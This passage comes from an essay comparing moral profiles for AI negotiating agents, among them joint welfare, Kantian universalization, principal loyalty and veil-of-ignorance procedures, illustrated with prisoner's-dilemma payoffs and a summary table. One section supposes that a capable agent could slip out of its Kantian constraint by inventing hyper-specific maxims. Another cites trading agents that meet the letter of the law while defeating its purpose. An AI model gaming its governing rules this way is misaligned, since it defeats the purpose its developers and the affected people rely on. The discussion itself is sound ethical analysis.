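In the running example, an observer with an equal chance of being either player expects 65 points from mutual cooperation, 50 if one player exploits the other, and 25 from mutual defection. If points measure utility, the observer wants the agent to cooperate whatever the other player does.

A sum of utilities can favour equality, although the usual objection is that a sum ignores distribution, since splits of 50-50 and 80-20 both add up to 100. Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities, which need not rise in proportion to points or even to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2.

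Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. If a sure amount of well-being is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of double that amount or nothing, then the best outcome for society is the one with the largest total well-being. If the sure amount is better for each person, then society should give extra weight to people with less, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Unlike inequity aversion, prioritarianism never supports levelling down, because it gives some weight to every gain to anyone.

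Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism, the view that only the total of well-being matters. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem needs a further premise of neutrality towards risk to do so. In defence of this premise, they suggest that the other premises imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everybody, and that neutrality is the most natural candidate because it favours neither caution nor daring. That is a fairly weak reason to let an AI agent ignore how well-being is distributed.

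Another of Harsanyi's theorems, which doesn't use an imaginary observer, assumes that individual and moral rankings both follow expected utility, and that whatever is better for everyone is better overall. The online essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.) The essay warns that an AI may choose something that is bad for everybody if it combines people's preferences in any way other than adding them up.

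A dilemma with T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10 shows how this could happen. An arbitrator who looks only at the lowest payoff gives each player 45 points. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gets 90 and who gets 10 would give each player 50 on average, so both would prefer the coin toss if they care only about their average points.

The example is not decisive. After the toss, the player left with 10 points has reason to complain, and some philosophers reject the assumption that an option that is better for everyone beforehand must be better overall. People who dislike risk may also prefer the sure 45 points. With square-root utility, 45 points have a utility of 6.7, while the coin toss has an expected utility of only 6.3.

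Most people don't seem to want compromises that maximize the total benefit. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants to choose between proposals that would benefit three equally large groups. For example, one proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, while another might save each group $51. The first has the larger sum ($203 against $153), but the second has a far larger product, and participants strongly preferred proposals with the larger product. Maximizing this product, known as the Nash product, is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, so Harsanyi could accept the participants' choices if utility rises with the logarithm of the benefit.

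Another objection is that an agent that maximizes joint welfare gives up its user's money whenever a stranger gains more than the user loses. In the running example, the agent cooperates even if the other player defects, which leaves its user with 10 points instead of 25 and gives the defector 90. Someone who hires an agent to negotiate for them would reasonably regard this as a betrayal.

A defender of joint welfare can reply that the impartial observer should compare whole practices rather than single deals. People may do better overall if they can trust their lawyers and agents to take their side, just as they benefit from impartial courts. On that view, joint welfare is a good standard for an arbitrator or for the rules that bind agents, and those rules may require a delegate to be loyal. This answers the charge of disloyalty, but the defender is no longer recommending that every agent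 maximize joint welfare.

### Kantian universalization

AI gives the Kantian question a practical meaning that it lacks for a single person.

1. A developer gives many copies of an agent the same preferences, so deciding how one copy acts is in effect deciding a policy for all of them.
2. The right way to judge a policy is by what happens when everyone under it follows it.
3. The agent should therefore choose as if others would act as it does, which means a high κ.

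The first premise is true only of the copies. The previous section showed that a developer who cares about its users' earnings should set κ to the copies' share of players. In the running example, if copies make up 10 percent of the market and everyone else defects, copies with a κ of 1 would still cooperate, earning their users 15.5 points on average instead of the 25 they would earn by defecting.

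The rule that would be best if everyone followed it can be a disaster when others don't. Philosophers call this the ideal-world objection. If every country disarmed, there would be no wars, but a country that disarms alone may be invaded.

Choosing a κ below 1 seems to help, because the agent then puts some weight on what others will really do. Against a certain defector, it cooperates only if

P − S ≤ κ/(1 − κ) × (R − P).

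The left side is what the agent loses by cooperating alone. In the running example, R − P is 40, so an agent with κ = 0.5 accepts a loss of up to 40 points, and one with κ = 0.9 accepts up to 360. An agent with κ = 1 accepts any loss, however large, so a lower κ helps protect the user from ruinous losses.

Kantian morality doesn't make the agent respond sensibly to whether others comply. When the players move at the same time, any κ high enough for mutual cooperation also lets defectors exploit the agent. An agent with κ = 0.3 even cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is the reverse of what anyone worried about compliance would want.

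A better answer is to universalize a conditional rule, such as "cooperate with those who cooperate". In the sequential dilemma, an agent with a moderate κ returns cooperation and punishes defection. Roemer's conditional Kantians similarly do their part only if enough others do. Both solutions depend on information about what others do, which an agent may not have when everyone acts at once.

Another difficulty is that every action fits many rules, or maxims in Kant's terms, and universalizing them can give different results. In the two-seller market, an agent with κ = 0.5 charges 8 if it universalizes by asking what would happen if every seller did the same, but 5 if it universalizes by imagining an equal chance of being a buyer or a seller.

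An agent that can describe its situation in great detail could also escape the Kantian term completely. Suppose its rule is to defect when dealing with this particular customer, on this date, over this contract. If nobody else is ever in those circumstances, everyone can follow the rule without changing anything. The payoff if all follow it equals the payoff the agent actually expects, so its utility is

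(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, y) = π(x, y),

whatever κ is. The agent then behaves exactly like *Homo economicus*. People can rationalize in this way too, but a capable AI system could generate such descriptions far more quickly.

The natural remedy is for someone other than the agent, such as a developer, to decide which facts a rule may mention. The developer could exclude names, dates and the side the agent is on. But the list of excluded facts would then determine much of what the agent does, and universalization doesn't specify what belongs on it. Choosing the list fairly would require something like the procedures discussed at the end of this section.

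Some Kantians instead want AI to respect people's capacity to choose for moral reasons. *Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) takes this demand from Kant and uses it to criticise the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI should learn people's preferences from their behaviour and help to satisfy them. Wright imagines a patient who refuses a treatment out of fear, although they know it would be good for them. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences might conclude that the patient really wants the treatment and manipulate them into having it. Wright wants an AI that would respect the refusal and help the patient with the fear. No value of κ produces this respect, because κ concerns only payoffs.

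### The principal's interests, within the law

Under the last three proposals, the agent would give up some of its user's money for other people. Someone who rejects that might argue as follows.

1. People may pursue their own interests within the law, and may appoint others to do it for them.
2. Where businesses compete and the law forbids serious harm, this usually serves other people well too.
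3. It is easier to hold a person responsible for an agent that only follows their interests than for one that balances several aims.
4. An AI agent should therefore maximize its principal's payoff within the law.

The two-seller market supports the second premise, because selfish sellers charge 6.67 there, less than sellers with κ = 0.5 who universalize only over each other. The third premise is also partly convincing. If an agent turns down a profitable deal, its principal can ask whether it made a mistake, but if the agent has a β of 0.24, the principal may not be able to tell a mistake from generosity.

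But selfishness doesn't always lead to good outcomes under competition. If two principals send selfish agents into the running example, each principal gets 25 points instead of 65, even though both agents serve their principals faithfully. Neither principal can solve the problem alone by sending an agent that always cooperates, because the other's selfish agent would exploit it.

Edelman and colleagues make this objection more broadly, arguing that an AI system that does exactly what its operator wants can still harm people whose goals conflict with the operator's. They expect trading programs to follow the letter of financial regulations while defeating their purpose. They also note that democracies take years or decades to change their rules, while technology changes quickly. A "within the law" condition therefore protects people least when an agent finds a harmful strategy that lawmakers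 haven't thought of.

Defenders can reply that this is a reason to improve the law, and in simple cases a better law would work. In the running example, a fine of more than 25 points for defecting, or a contract with the same penalty, would make cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent whatever the other does. But a court must be able to tell who defected, which is easy if someone fails to deliver goods and hard if two pricing agents settle on a high price without an agreement.

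Principals may also have a selfish reason to appoint an agent that isn't selfish. Suppose an agent is inequity-averse with α = β = 0.5, and agents can recognize each other's type. Two of these agents can settle on mutual cooperation and earn 65 points each. If one meets a selfish agent, both defect and earn 25 points each, the same as a selfish agent would have earned in its place. The principal therefore loses nothing by appointing the inequity-averse agent, and gains 40 points whenever two such agents meet and cooperate.

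This holds even if recognition is imperfect. Suppose the inequity-averse agent wrongly trusts a selfish agent in a fifth of their meetings and loses 15 points each time. Appointing it still benefits the principal if more than about 7 percent of the other agents are also inequity-averse, provided that inequity-averse agents always recognize each other. A defender of self-interest can accept this, since the goal is still the principal's earnings, but an agent with different preferences may then be the best way to reach that goal.

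### A fair procedure, or a profile for each role

None of these arguments is likely to convince everyone. That is itself the starting point for another proposal.

1. Reasonable people disagree about which moral theory is right.
2. A developer who simply picks one imposes its own values on everybody the agent affects.
3. A fair procedure for choosing principles avoids this.
4. The agent should therefore follow the principles that such a procedure selects.

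The best-known candidate is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it, so they can't favour themselves. Rawls thought they would choose principles that give priority to the worst off. Harsanyi, who used nearly the same device, thought they would choose to maximize overall welfare.

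Weidinger and colleagues tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in fields ranging from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the members with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

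In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose the principle of giving priority to the worst off. In the two largest studies, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half of those who knew their position chose the principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent of those behind the veil did.

Many participants also stood by their choice when the researchers later gave them a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In the second study, some participants had first chosen to help the worst off and then received a good field, so they stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of the others. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest and then received a poor field, the corresponding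 figures were only 29 and 33 percent. This is useful evidence about which preferences people endorse on reflection, although the second choice was hypothetical.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked why participants had chosen as they did. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent and their political orientation for even less. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst off will naturally mention fairness, even if something else led to the choice.

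The fifth study showed participants the same charts of who would get what, but called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words. The veil then had no significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues take this to mean that people need a description in words to reason morally about the options. If they do, whoever writes the description may influence the result. One of the original descriptions mentioned disadvantaged players, while the other mentioned only trees.

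The result also depends on the options offered, and participants could choose between only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone and the largest possible total above it. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred the largest total to the highest minimum, and their own participants favoured the Nash product. A fair procedure can therefore produce at least four different principles, depending on how the organizers set it up.

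A more general complaint is that the veil makes people ignore too much about real life. The textbook chapter *Unit 5* accepts this but argues that the veil still corrects for how people's own concerns bias their thinking about justice. That is a good reason to consult the veil, but not to treat its result as final. Weidinger and colleagues themselves say that such evidence can inform the moral question but can't settle it.

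Weidinger and colleagues' assistant also served a whole group rather than a single principal, so it was closer to an arbitrator than to an agent that bargains for one side. They suggest studying what people would choose if one of the parties owned the AI. Rawls likewise meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society. Scholars disagree about whether these include private companies, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes, so applying his principles to a single negotiation requires a further argument.

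This suggests giving agents different profiles for different roles. An agent that divides a shared resource could give priority to the worst off, and one that sells a user's car could pursue the user's interests within the law. People already expect different conduct from a judge and a lawyer. People behind a veil of ignorance might well choose this arrangement, since any of them could turn out to need an impartial judge or a loyal representative.

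The difficulty is deciding which role an agent has. A company would often prefer to call its agent a delegate, because a delegate owes other people least. One agent may also have two roles, as when an online marketplace's assistant advises buyers and earns a commission from sellers. The best answer is to make roles public and let someone other than the company assign them, as with judges. Someone would still have to choose a profile for each role, and the arguments about the other five proposals would apply to each choice.

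### Six profiles in three cases

The table applies the profiles to three cases: the simultaneous version of the running example, an 80-20 offer that leaves both players with 10 if the agent refuses, and the two-seller market. It assumes the agent is certain what the other player in the dilemma will do. The prices are what two sellers with the same profile would both charge in equilibrium if they considered only each other. Three of the profiles allow a range of prices, because sellers who care about the gap between them or about the poorer of the two may be unwilling to move away from a price they share. For the sixth proposal, the table uses the principle that most participants chose behind the veil of ignorance in Weidinger and colleagues' study. If profiles vary by role, a delegate might follow the fifth row and an arbitrator the third or sixth.

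| Profile | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | 80-20 offer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (α = 0.16, β = 0.24, κ = 0.10) | Cooperate, narrowly | Defect | Accept | 6.55 to 7.84 |
| Inequity aversion (α = β = 0.5) | Cooperate | Defect | Refuse | 6 to 10 |
| Joint welfare | Cooperate | Cooperate | Accept | 10 (0 if buyers count too) |
| Kantian (κ = 0.5) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Accept | 8 (5 if buyers count too) |
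| Principal's interests, within the law | Defect | Defect | Accept | 6.67 |
| Fair procedure: priority to the worst off | Cooperate | Defect | Accept | 6.67 or more |
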